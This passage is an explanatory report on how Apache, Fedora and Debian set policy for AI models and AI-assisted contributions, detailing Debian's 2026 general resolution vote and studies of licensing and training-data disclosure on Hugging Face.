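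Older OpenNLP models remain a problem. Apache Stanbol, a project now retired, could not include them in its releases because their licence was stricter than Apache's, according to its *OpenNLP Models License Issue*. Its build program instead downloaded them when needed and warned the user. OpenNLP's reports to the Apache Software Foundation board show that it took its older models to the legal committee in 2024. None of these requests concerned a large language model whose maker had published the weights but kept the data secret.

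### Sponsorship and the Responsible AI Initiative

On 8 April 2026 the Apache Software Foundation (2026) launched its Responsible AI Initiative, which is separate from the RAIL Initiative. Anthropic gave the first $1.5 million, and Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, gave $250,000. The foundation wants to raise $10 million and run the initiative for at least three years. It plans to give projects access to AI models and tools, support Apache software that AI developers rely on, and pay for events.

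The Apache Software Foundation appointed Jeff Genender to lead the initiative in July, according to the foundation's *About* page, and volunteers do the work in four groups. Their draft advice, including the foundation's *Policy recommendations*, says contributors should follow their project's disclosure practices, check the tool's terms, keep in mind that purely AI-generated work may have no copyright, and understand the code well enough to explain it. The drafts are unofficial, and projects may "adopt, adapt, or ignore" them.

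The drafts also differ from the official guidance in places. The initiative wants projects to reserve the label "Co-authored-by" for people, while the legal committee accepts it for naming an AI tool. Another draft, the Apache Software Foundation's *AI-generated code in Apache projects*, quotes the part of the contributor agreement that lets people submit work they didn't create if they identify its source. The legal committee considers this impractical for AI output because the source is generally unknowable.

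Critics questioned how the foundation presented Anthropic's gift. The news site FOSS Force noted in *Apache Spins Anthropic’s $1.5M Into ‘Responsible AI’ Initiative* (2026) that the foundation first announced the money as support for its infrastructure, and a day later as seed money for the initiative. The two purposes overlap, since the initiative also supports security and release systems, but donors and volunteers could reasonably have expected to hear about both at once.

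The Apache Software Foundation maintains that sponsorship supports independence. Its announcement of Anthropic's gift included a statement that such support helps ensure the "long-term strength, independence, and security" of widely used systems. The foundation describes the initiative as vendor-neutral and has invited other AI companies to contribute. Its *Project Services & Expectations* also requires projects to govern themselves free of "undue commercial influence".

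That rule protects projects, but Anthropic gave the money to the foundation, whose legal committee decides what terms AI vendors, including Anthropic, may impose on contributors' code. Nothing so far suggests that the gift has softened those rules. The committee wrote the guidance almost three years before the gift, and between May 2025 and August 2026 it made the first condition stricter by requiring vendors' terms to grant enough rights in the output. More sponsors would make the foundation less dependent on any one of them, but if all were AI companies, they would share an interest in Apache accepting AI-written code.

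### Fedora treats weights as content

While preparing PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, Fedora's packagers had been leaving out trained weights because of lawsuits over AI and copyright. In early 2024 one of them, kaitlynabdo, used *Packaging Weights/Pre-trained models for PyTorch* to ask the Fedora Engineering Steering Committee what they should do.

The engineering committee closed the request and sent the packagers to Fedora's legal mailing list, because the committee handles technical questions, not copyright. One packager replied that Red Hat's lawyers had already told the packagers privately that it was not a legal issue. Fedora trusts other software projects to license their own work, and the lawyers saw no reason to treat weights differently. As the packager remembered, the lawyers had called it a policy question for the committee.

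The packagers then asked about model weights on the public legal list. Richard Fontana, the Red Hat lawyer who later ran for OSI's board, saw no good reason not to treat weights as "content", a category that includes images and sound. He had thought the engineering committee might want to compare weights to compiled code, but it didn't seem to want to take a position. He advised looking at training data case by case at first, and thought it possible but unlikely that Fedora would reject a model because of something its maker disclosed or failed to disclose.

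A year later Fontana campaigned to repeal OSAID. This is compatible with his earlier decision about what Fedora would distribute, because the dispute at OSI was about what people may call open. He argued that packaging weights doesn't mean Fedora claims they are open source, just as it makes no such claim about firmware.

Fedora's *License Approval* now lists model weight files as an example of content. Fedora allows content licences, unlike code licences, to prohibit modification. It explains this looser standard as a pragmatic choice, because free programs sometimes need non-free material to be useful and copyright may protect such material only weakly. Both reasons apply to model weights. The Fedora Council has the final say on licences but normally leaves the decision to Red Hat's specialists.

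The exceptions don't cover restrictions on use, so Fedora would presumably still reject a RAIL licence. It had already rejected the licence on Meta's LLaMA. Fedora can include a model with a permissive licence and secret training data, which would at best be a grey area in Debian. Fedora would even accept weights that nobody is legally allowed to fine-tune.

This treatment looks odd given Fedora's reasons for building software from source. *What can be packaged* requires packagers to build programs from source because prebuilt ones might contain something malicious and are practically impossible to patch. Content is exempt, which poses little risk for a picture, but a model can contain the kind of back door that worried Allbery. Fedora also prohibits offensive content, and its engineering committee can refuse content. The rule's examples are things like wallpaper and clip art, so it's unclear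 how Fedora would judge a model that can produce offensive text on request.

Programs that download weights raised a separate problem. PyTorch's image library fetches them from the internet the first time someone uses a model, often recording the download only in a log. One set of weights had a non-commercial licence that Fedora would have refused in a package. Fontana wanted a consistent position on whether programs could get around the licensing rules in this way. Another participant thought it was a question of philosophy and suggested asking users before the first download. Fedora bans software that depends on downloading code, but that rule probably doesn't cover weights, because Fedora classed them as content.

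### Fedora's policy on AI-assisted contributions

Fedora took more than a year to agree on rules for its contributors, starting with a survey in 2024. Brockmeier (2025) reported in *Fedora floats AI-assisted contributions policy* that the organisers wanted a positive tone, so respondents couldn't say that AI was a poor fit for every task. After complaints, the organisers withdrew the survey and published a revised version a week later. About 3,000 people answered, more than 1,750 of them users rather than contributors. Greg Sutcliffe, who analysed the answers for the council, said the sample was too biased to show what Fedora thought. "No" was usually the most common answer, though respondents minded AI less in testing and infrastructure than in the operating system itself.

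The Fedora Council's *Council Policy Proposal*, which Jason Brooks posted as a draft on 25 September 2025, said the survey had given "a clear message" that AI could help Fedora, alongside worries about privacy, ethics and quality. Several contributors pointed out that this was a generous reading of the results.

Fedora's draft policy encouraged AI assistance, made contributors responsible for their work, and asked them to disclose significant help from AI. Some people objected that nobody would bother to disclose if disclosure was only encouraged, and that saying AI "should not" make the final decision on a contribution still allowed it to. Mike McGrath, a Red Hat vice president, thought the draft was too restrictive. He saw no reason to rule out an automated reviewer that proved reliable, and feared Fedora would become less innovative than Red Hat's other projects. An IBM employee objected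 to the term "AI slop".

Fabio Valentini of the engineering committee doubted that most contributors wanted this kind of innovation. Other critics thought the draft had a double standard, because it expected companies that trained on Fedora's data to respect its licences but encouraged contributors to use tools whose makers had ignored other projects' licences. One reader, stefanha, pointed out that contributors had no free tool for checking whether AI output complied with a licence. Another reader replied that people already had to vouch for code they wrote after reading other people's, and could choose a different tool. stefanha answered that programmers who copy code can look up its licence, but chatbots don't supply one with their output. stefanha's answer seems right, and Apache's guidance at least suggests ways to check, though they often fail.

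Council members disagreed too. David Cantrell would have preferred a ban like the one at Gentoo, another volunteer Linux project. Jef Spaleta, Fedora's project leader, argued that a ban would only stop people from talking about how they used AI. A ban can still give a project grounds to act when it catches someone using AI, as rules against plagiarism do. But Spaleta's argument is persuasive if the aim is to learn how contributors use AI, because they need to be able to admit it safely.

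Brooks shortened the draft, removed the wording about slop, used firmer terms and disclosed that he had relied heavily on AI tools for the revision. The policy needed at least three of the council's eight members in favour and none against, so one member could have blocked it. According to Fedora's *Council Policy Proposal* thread, anyone voting against had to attend the meeting and explain why, and the council would then look for a compromise. In *Policy on AI-Assisted Contributions to be voted on by Council soon*, Aoife Moloney (2025) announced the policy's approval on 22 October and said the council expected to update it as the technology changed.

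The final *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) is narrower than the draft. It leaves out the sections on AI features for users and on training with Fedora's data. Contributors must disclose AI use when they take a significant part of a contribution from a tool without changing it, and should disclose other uses where that might be useful, so those who edit AI-written code have much more discretion over disclosure. AI may help review contributions, but it may not be the only or final judge of their merits, and it may not evaluate a person's standing in the community. Large projects that would change how Fedora works need a separate discussion with the council.

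The policy doesn't define "contribution". One participant asked whether packagers who import a new version of a program must declare any AI-written code in it, and thought this would be impractical. Another suggested that the policy covered only what people write for Fedora itself, leaving upstream developers to make their own rules. On that reading, Fedora avoids the problem that Glaser's text would have created for Debian with the Linux kernel. A supporter of the open wording argued that any definition would leave out some kinds of work, and that the council should revise the policy if poor AI-generated material became common in one part of Fedora.

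## Debian votes on generative AI, 2026

In August 2026 Debian's developers voted on whether contributors may use generative AI tools in their Debian work. They did not vote on which AI models Debian may ship, a question left open when the 2025 resolution on training data lapsed. Even the strictest text on the 2026 ballot exempted AI-related software, so programs that run models could have stayed in the archive.

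The sponsor lists also suggest that packaging AI models and using AI tools are separate questions. Debian lists Christian Kastner, Andrea Pappacoda and Gunnar Wolf among the sponsors of Mo Zhou's 2025 proposal to keep models without training data out of main. In 2026 Kastner sponsored two texts that permitted AI tools, Pappacoda sponsored one that asked everyone to avoid them, and Wolf sponsored two that allowed them with reservations.

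### Two years without a policy

Debian's developers discussed a policy on AI-generated contributions in May 2024, a few weeks after Gentoo banned them. *Debian dismisses AI-contributions policy* (Brockmeier, 2024) reports that Tiago Bortoletto Vaz, who helps assess people applying to become Debian developers, feared that such material was already harming the project. He suspected that some membership applications and talk proposals for Debian's conference contained it, but gave no examples because he couldn't prove anything and didn't want to expose anyone.

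Ansgar Burchardt called generative AI "just another tool" and pointed out that Debian does not ban the anonymity network Tor, which people can also misuse. Russ Allbery thought a ban would be unenforceable and achieve little, because upstream projects would use the tools anyway. He worried more about the volume of "low-quality garbage", but thought Debian could already tell people to stop sending it. Charles Plessy would probably have voted against current commercial tools, which he called "copyright laundering machines", though he did not object to models trained on works whose owners had agreed. After six days, Vaz conceded that developers were far from a consensus.

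In February 2026 the former Debian leader Lucas Nussbaum circulated a draft resolution in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (Nussbaum, 2026) that would allow AI-assisted work under seven conditions. He borrowed from the policies of the Linux Foundation, Fedora and the plotting library Matplotlib. He disclosed that he had used AI tools to improve the draft and that one had suggested the seventh condition, which forbids giving such tools confidential information.

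The draft could have linked the two questions by favouring tools built on open models. Nussbaum saw some hope in open-weight models that people could run themselves or that organisations friendly to free software could host. But he doubted that the resolution should treat these models differently from proprietary services, and noted that no other project with a similar policy had done so. Debian did not vote on the draft that spring.

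On 22 July, Matthias Geiger, working with Jesse Rhodes, proposed a ban on AI-assisted contributions (Linuxiac, *Debian Developers Debate Ban on AI-Assisted Contributions*, 2026). Other developers proposed seven alternatives, including an amended version of Nussbaum's February draft. Debian extended the discussion to 13 August and held the vote from 15 to 28 August.

### What the eight options required

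The table groups the options by how they would have treated contributors who use AI. The ballot's term for AI tools was LLMs (large language models).

| Approach | Proposer and title | What contributors could do | Disclosure of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | Geiger, "No LLM contributions to Debian via Social Contract" | Nothing written with AI help could go into Debian's own work | Not applicable |
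| Prohibit | Gard Spreemann, "Debian is created by humans" | Use AI to research or criticise, but not submit its output | Not applicable |
| Restrict | Ian Jackson, "Reject LLMs as far as practical" | Write all messages to people without AI; avoid it elsewhere on request | Compulsory |
| Discourage | Tobias Frost, "A cautious approach to generative AI" | Use AI, though Debian would encourage them to avoid it | Encouraged |
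| Discourage | Holger Levsen, "Avoid the use of LLM" | The same, mainly because of climate change | Appreciated |
| Permit with conditions | Nussbaum, "Allow AI-Assisted Contributions with conditions" | Use AI if they check the tool's terms, verify licences and understand the work | They should disclose it |
| Permit with conditions | Pierre-Elliott Bécue, "Accept AI contributions for Debian specific work" | Use AI if they understand the work and submit it themselves | They should mark it, except for light uses such as autocompletion |
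| Apply the usual standards | Marc Haber, "Responsible Use of Generative AI" | Use AI if they review the output and take responsibility for it | Encouraged, not required |

Geiger made the fullest case for a ban. Debian demands clear copyright and licensing from every contributor, and nobody can yet say who owns AI output. A new contributor who relies on a chatbot might submit packaging that mixes conventions from different decades and be unable to fix it, leaving the extra work to the reviewer. AI companies' scrapers had also overloaded Debian's web services, making some of them unreachable. Geiger described the ban as a statement of intent and trusted developers to follow it in good faith.

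Spreemann wanted to address the burden on reviewers without policing anyone's tools. A developer who asks a chatbot to find faults in a patch has to deal with any bad advice, while one who submits a patch the chatbot wrote leaves the checking to someone else. Spreemann's rule is better designed than Geiger's because it concerns what contributors hand to other people. But neither rule is easy to enforce, since reviewers usually can't tell whether a person typed a line or pasted it.

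Bécue considered a ban unenforceable and counterproductive. Jackson thought a complete ban impractical because many upstream projects accept AI-written code, but he wanted disciplinary action against people who broke his narrower rules. All four texts that took a side on this point dealt mainly with Debian's own work. None required Debian to remove upstream software written with AI, whereas Thorsten Glaser's 2025 proposal might have.

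Sponsoring a text did not necessarily mean preferring it. Allbery sponsored the texts by Bécue, Frost and Spreemann, which could not all become Debian's policy. Levsen's text had 17 sponsors, more than any other, but finished fifth.

### How Debian counted the votes

Debian tallied 425 ballots, according to its *vote 002 results* (2026). With 1,045 developers, Debian had a quorum of about 48.5, so an option first needed at least that many voters to rank it above "None of the above". All eight options easily met the quorum.

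Each option then needed a majority against "None of the above". Geiger's ban would have amended the Social Contract, so it needed more than three votes for every one against. It lost 144 to 257, so it would have failed even if it had needed only a simple majority. Jackson's text also failed, by 176 to 230, though it needed only a simple majority.

Debian compared the remaining options by the Condorcet method, which treats each ballot as a set of choices between pairs. A ballot that ranks Haber's text first, Nussbaum's second and Spreemann's third adds one vote for Haber over Nussbaum, one for Haber over Spreemann and one for Nussbaum over Spreemann. Debian then adds up the votes from all the ballots and checks whether one option beats every other in a direct contest.

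Haber's text beat Nussbaum's by 203 to 148, and 74 voters expressed no preference between the two. The table lists the options in finishing order, with the same comparison for each and the earlier test against "None of the above".

| Option | Voters who ranked it above / below "None of the above" | Voters who preferred Haber's text / this option |
|---|---|---|
| Haber: usual standards | 281 / 126 | – |
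| Nussbaum: permission with conditions | 267 / 139 | 203 / 148 |
| Frost: cautious approach | 276 / 133 | 210 / 130 |
| Bécue: permission for Debian's own work | 259 / 146 | 232 / 115 |
| Levsen: avoid AI because of the climate | 225 / 176 | 244 / 154 |
| Spreemann: no AI output | 213 / 192 | 251 / 139 |
| None of the above | – | 281 / 126 |
| Jackson: reject as far as practical | 176 / 230 | 272 / 127 |
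| Geiger: ban | 144 / 257 | 287 / 115 |

A group's preferences can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If that happens, Debian's rules discard the weakest defeats until there is a winner. The August vote had no cycles, and each option in the table beat every option below it. The closest contest was for second place, where Nussbaum's text beat Frost's by 178 to 173.

Ranked voting suited a ballot with so many similar proposals. If each voter had marked only one option, the Haber, Nussbaum and Bécue proposals would have split the votes of people who wanted to permit AI tools, and a proposal that most voters opposed could have come first. Ranking let voters place all three above a ban and still show which one they preferred.

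### Tolerating an option and preferring it

Majorities preferred both Haber's text and Spreemann's to "None of the above", although Haber's allowed developers to submit AI output and Spreemann's did not. It would therefore be accurate but misleading to report that just over half of the voters accepted a rule against AI output.

The two texts received 281 and 213 votes against "None of the above", a total of 494 votes from 425 ballots, so at least 69 people must have ranked both above it. A voter could reasonably prefer a clear rule of either kind, because a win for "None of the above" would have left Debian with no agreed position and it might have had to repeat the argument. These votes measure only which texts people would accept. When the two texts were compared directly, voters preferred Haber's to Spreemann's by 251 to 139.

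Ludditus' *Will Debian succumb to the idiocy of its people?* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes Nussbaum as saying after the vote that the community had split 64 to 36 per cent between the winner and the most popular ban, and 61 to 39 per cent between the winner and the most popular text discouraging AI. The figures match the contests with Spreemann's and Levsen's texts, and they leave out people who ranked the two options equally. The 36 per cent did not necessarily all want a ban most, since some may have ranked a milder text first and still put Spreemann's above Haber's.

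### What the vote says about disclosure

Haber's text encourages contributors to disclose that they used AI but explicitly doesn't require it. Nussbaum wrote that they "should disclose" it whenever a tool generated or substantially assisted a significant part of their work, including emails and bug reports. In February, he had applied this only to output that contributors took from a tool unchanged. The wording was still weaker than his rule on confidential information, which contributors "must not" send to untrusted services.

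Some voters may have thought the difference was larger. *Debian General Resolution* (2026), a side-by-side guide on Debian's website for developers' personal pages, listed disclosure as "Required" under both Nussbaum's and Bécue's texts. The guide carried a warning that AI had helped to generate it and that it might contain errors. A companion page could fill in a ballot. It is unclear how many people used either.

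Developers chose Haber's text over Nussbaum's by 55 votes, but the margin does not show what they thought about disclosure, because the texts also differed in other ways. Nussbaum acknowledged concerns about the environment, free software and AI companies' scrapers, while Haber emphasised how much time the tools could save volunteers. Nussbaum asked contributors to check the terms of their AI tools. Haber left licensing to their judgment and declined to take a position on whether AI output is copyrightable.

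Other contests don't settle whether voters preferred voluntary disclosure either. Frost's text, like Haber's, made disclosure voluntary, and it lost narrowly to Nussbaum's. But it also discouraged AI use, which might have led some supporters of voluntary disclosure to rank it low. Debian could have tested voters' preference on disclosure by putting two versions of one text on the ballot that differed only in that clause. Glaser had suggested the same approach in February for a disagreement about non-free software. Debian asks less of its contributors than Fedora, which requires disclosure in some cases, and about as much as Apache, which recommends it.

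### The secret ballot and two voters' reasons

Debian's voters could keep their choices private. On its page for the 2026 leader election, Debian (2026) explains that the public tally sheet identifies each ballot by a code instead of a name, and that voters receive a key to check that their own ballot was counted. Unlike the Open Source Initiative's public spreadsheet of initialled votes, Debian's system lets outsiders recount the ballots without learning who cast them.

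Turnout was about 41 per cent, up from 33 per cent in the leader election that April, though that election had only one candidate. Kurt Roeckx, the project secretary, counted 347 voters out of 1,039 developers in the April election.

Debian developer Raphaël Hertzog explained his vote in *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM* (Hertzog, 2026), two days before polls closed. He said he hesitated to do so because he had friends on every side, and was glad that the ballot was secret. He would make AI disappear if he could, because he doesn't think its benefits currently justify its downsides. But he expected the next generation to learn programming and packaging with these tools, and thought that refusing them would make it harder to attract newcomers. He also thought a statement from Debian would have negligible influence on politicians, so he gave priority to a clear answer about contributions.

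Hertzog ranked Nussbaum's and Bécue's texts first, then Frost's and Levsen's, then Haber's, which he thought was close to the status quo and did not address people's concerns enough. He put "None of the above" next and the three texts that restricted or banned AI last. His ballot therefore counted against Haber's text, the eventual winner, in four pairwise contests and for it in the other four, so even voters who ranked it well below their favourite could help it win.

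Wouter Verhelst, another developer, was closest to Levsen's position. In grep.be's *Programming and GR 2026 002* (2026), he compared LLMs to earlier programming languages that people had wrongly expected to make programmers unnecessary. He objected to how companies currently build the models, including their energy use and disregard for licences, but saw no technical reason why this had to continue. He wanted a statement that condemned present practice and left room for better models. This is a coherent reason to oppose both a permanent ban and a text that omits how companies build the tools.

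### Reactions to the result

The losing side included people who wanted to ban AI and people who wanted to permit it but criticize it more. Nussbaum regretted that the winning text did not acknowledge legitimate concerns about the environment, copyright, free-software communities and scraping. Slashdot's *Debian Decides* also quotes him as saying that Debian now had to accommodate "the very large minority" that wanted to ban or discourage AI.

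Antoine Le Gonidec, who had sponsored four proposals to ban, restrict or discourage AI, resigned. In a message that Ludditus reproduces, he called Haber's proposal the most favourable to LLMs of all the options and refused to be part of a project that stayed neutral about "fascist-backed technology". Hertzog had expected some people to leave whichever side won.

Joey Hess, who left Debian 12 years earlier, made a more practical criticism on joeyh.name. Debian's packaging files used to be long and repetitive, and volunteers gradually replaced most of that text with debhelper, a set of tools that does the work automatically. Hess thought he might have used an LLM to write the repetitive files instead if he had had one 30 years ago. He feared that AI tools would make the project dependent on proprietary software and remove the incentive to simplify Debian's rules. None of the eight options addressed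 the loss of that incentive, because contributors can follow every rule on quality and honesty and still use AI to put up with a bad process.

News sites mostly presented the result as a compromise. Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable* (2026) called it a middle path, and Techzine's *Debian project will not ban the use of AI* contrasted it with both the bans or tight restrictions at Gentoo, NetBSD and OpenBSD and the Linux kernel's more open approach. It's FOSS's *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community* predicted that Debian's example would encourage other projects to accept AI. The adopted text neither endorses nor prohibits AI, so "middle path" fits its wording, but in practice it was one of the most permissive options on the ballot because it adds little to what Debian already expected of contributors.

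Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* made the strongest criticism of the rule itself, which is that Debian relies on human review to catch bad AI output but has added no new check, and a reviewer still sees only the proposed change. The article cites an analysis by the company OX Security of more than 300 code repositories, which found that AI-written code was no worse line for line than people's code, but there was much more of it, so teams reviewed it less thoroughly. This is a serious problem for a project that depends on volunteers' time. The limit on bulk changes should help, since contributors should discuss mass bug reports or large automated changes before making them, and a person must remain accountable.

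Haber regretted the loss of contributors, though he thought it would have happened whichever side won, and called the process a "mess of a GR" (general resolution). He thought it was too early for a final decision and suggested revisiting the subject in about two years. Debian may not need another vote to do so, because his text describes the project's current position and allows it to evolve by consensus. One developer wanted the next discussion to distinguish between models that people run on their own computers and commercial online services, partly because users could better control what went into a local model's training.

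Developers also have to work out whether a package's maintainer may refuse AI-assisted contributions. Jackson's and Frost's texts would have explicitly allowed this, but Haber's doesn't mention it. Hertzog had hoped that, if the vote favored AI tools, Debian would issue a further statement letting each maintainer or team ban them from its own packages.

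## How models released in 2025 and 2026 compare with the norms

Debian and the other open-source bodies control only what they distribute themselves. Most models reach the public through Hugging Face, where uploaders choose a model's licence and how much to say about its data. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025. Several research groups have measured how far publishers of these models follow the norms when nobody makes them.

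### Which licences publishers choose

RedMonk, an analyst firm that studies software developers, made the largest count. It scanned about 2.9 million models in May 2026 and found that almost 70 per cent had no licence (*License Distribution on Hugging Face*, 2026). If copyright protects a model and its maker grants no licence, nobody else may redistribute it, so Debian and Fedora could not package it even if the maker would not object.

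Most of these models have hardly any users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 accounted for 97.6 per cent of downloads since June 2020. Publishers of popular models are much more likely to list a licence. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found a licence on about 73 per cent of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found one on 85 per cent of the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026.

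Two other teams collected the licence labels of nearly every model on the site in the first half of 2025. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, gathered 605,367 labels from 1.6 million models. McDuff and colleagues, who wanted better tools for tracking whether people obey use restrictions, found almost 650,000 licensed models among 1.7 million. The table shows shares among licensed models only, and some shares are calculated from the published counts.

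| Count | Models without a licence | Open-source or permissive licence | Licence or policy restricting use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues, April 2025 | About 63% | 62.8% | 19.0% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | About 62% | 61.5% | 12.1% |
| Chae and colleagues, top 500, January 2026 | 15% | About 72% | About 25% |
| RedMonk, May 2026 | Almost 70% | More than two thirds | Not totalled |

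Most models released in 2025 and 2026 have open-source licences, most commonly Apache 2.0. A sizeable minority have licences that restrict use. Their share is highest among the most popular models, largely because Meta and Google put such restrictions on Llama and Gemma. Two 2025 counts of restricted models differ by seven percentage points, probably because the teams classified unusual licences differently. Neither count is above the 20 per cent that an earlier study found after the first wave of RAIL licences, so use restrictions may have stopped becoming more common.

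The labels are also less reliable than the totals suggest. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who passes on a work to include a copy of the licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95.8 per cent of 4,077 models labelled with Apache 2.0, MIT or a similar licence lacked the full licence text, compared with only about 8 per cent of 16,408 applications on GitHub. GitHub users expect a licence file in every project, while Hugging Face users choose a licence in the settings of the model's page. The omission is easy to fix and probably seldom reflects bad faith, but Debian's reviewers would still have to ask the model's maker about it.

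Other labels are wrong. RedMonk pointed to models with an Apache licence whose makers had trained them using Llama, which Llama's terms don't allow. It also noted that some models from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, and from the French company Mistral carry a "Modified MIT" licence that is no longer open source because of the modifications.

### How often publishers describe their data

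Hugging Face gives publishers a field for listing the datasets they trained on. The permissive-washing study found that only 7.1 per cent of 1.9 million models used it in August 2025. In Erfan and colleagues' sample of more popular models, about 39 per cent did. Both figures miss publishers who describe their data elsewhere, such as in a research paper. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that about two thirds of models have a descriptive page, but half of those pages are shorter than about 240 words.

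Longpre and colleagues avoided this problem by paying trained people to read about the models. Their sample, the 200 most-downloaded models in each week, included 2,875 models and covered about half of all downloads. The table breaks down those downloads.

| Training data | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

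Some of this fall comes from a change in what people download. Before late 2022, about three quarters of downloads were of small models such as BERT, which are used to search and classify text and were often trained on well-known public datasets. People now download far more models that generate text and images, whose makers have more commercial reason to withhold information. The trend would be less worrying if downloads of documented models had held steady while downloads of undocumented ones grew, but download shares can't show whether that happened.

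OSI's definition, OSAID, covers code and legal terms as well as data, and it doesn't require makers to release their data. Longpre and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they describe the models with available data as meeting it. The 39.8 per cent figure reflects a stricter rule on data and leaves out the definition's other requirements.

Large companies have also become less open by another measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that their average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 index added questions and companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages are not directly comparable. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

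Even a published list of datasets may not satisfy Debian. The popular small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which programs use to compare the meaning of sentences, has an Apache 2.0 label and a list of 21 training datasets. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of these datasets had no declared licence and three had licences that require derived works to keep the same terms. By Mo Zhou's 2019 definition, it is a ToxicCandy model, because it has a free licence but was trained partly on data that is not free. At least 1,656 applications on GitHub use it.

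The same researchers traced 232,270 routes from a dataset through a model to an application, and 62.3 per cent included at least one item with no declared licence. They could study only models whose makers list their data, so the figure for the rest of the site could be higher or lower. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the cases in which a model had a licence but its data did not. These datasets include ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and BookCorpus, a collection of books. Projects trying to follow a strict rule on data would therefore often have trouble with the same few collections. Replacing or properly licensing them would help thousands of projects, but the photographs and books belong to many people, and nobody could get permission from them all quickly.

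Secrecy about training data makes lawsuits over pirated books harder to bring but doesn't prevent them, which partly weakens OSI's argument that openness about data mainly exposes honest developers to lawsuits. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT license label until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. Anthropic, which doesn't publish its training data, later settled a US lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion. The court had held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not.

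### Models that publish their data

A few groups do publish nearly everything. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They used it to train two Comma models with seven billion weights each, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports that these models did about as well as models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text.

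This is the best evidence so far that a free-data rule need not produce bad models. But it covers only one small model size and compares models trained on equal amounts of text. In practice, developers who scrape the whole web can collect far more text than those who need an open licence for every page.

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in late 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. It also published the training data, the code used to filter the data and remove duplicates, the training code and logs, and copies of the weights saved at each stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the larger reasoning model as the strongest yet whose makers had released everything. Someone who suspects that a particular document affected the model can look for it in the data and compare the weights saved before and after the stage that used it.

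*Apertus* (2025) introduced models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights from a Swiss public research effort. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the release terms for their successor, which came out in October 2026. The weights and code are under Apache 2.0, and every training dataset is public. The team published the data it made itself and, for other people's data, a spreadsheet identifying each dataset and the version used. Anyone who wants to repeat the training has to get those datasets from their original providers. This works as long as the providers keep them online, and Debian's experience with the backgammon program gnubg suggests that some won't.

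Companies sometimes release more than a model's final weights. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion weights, trained entirely on AMD's processors and released with its data mixtures, code and the weights from every major stage. It averaged 76.7 on a set of standard tests before fine-tuning and 73.2 on a different set afterwards. Its makers say these scores match or beat those of models that use a similar number of weights at a time, including some whose data was kept secret.

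### The strongest open-weight models

In October and November 2026 two companies released much larger models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. When it launched, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above every other open-weight model and above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its main index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*). Mistral Large 4 has a trillion weights, and Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding.

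| Model | Weights | What its makers published about its data | Result they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1 | 7 billion | All the data, openly licensed | Level with models trained on as much unlicensed text |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | All the data, with code and logs | Strongest fully open reasoning model at release |
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion, 2.8 billion used at a time | Data mixtures and code | 73.2 average after fine-tuning |
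| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion, 49 billion used at a time | At its preview, that it covers over 160 languages | Best open-weight model for coding |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 2.8 trillion | At launch, a broad account of the fine-tuning | 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test |

The results come from different tests, so the table can't show how many points separate Olmo 3 from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the difference is certainly large. On Terminal-Bench, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts its model just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 66.4 per cent, and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, at 58.2. None of the fully open projects compares its own models with any of that class.

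The companies' announcements give little information about data. Moonshot says it used much more computing power than before for reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains". In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that Moonshot's announcement is a launch post, not a technical report. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026) gives the hardware, the training time of about two months and the number of languages. Nobody could rebuild either model from this information, so it falls far short of what OSAID requires. Neither model could enter Debian's main archive under any of the four texts that developers wrote in 2025.

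The total number of weights exaggerates the gap between these models and the open ones. Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 are mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into parts and use only a few of them for each token. Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion weights per token, fewer than the 70 billion in the first Apertus. Mistral's advantage probably comes more from the amount and quality of training than from size.

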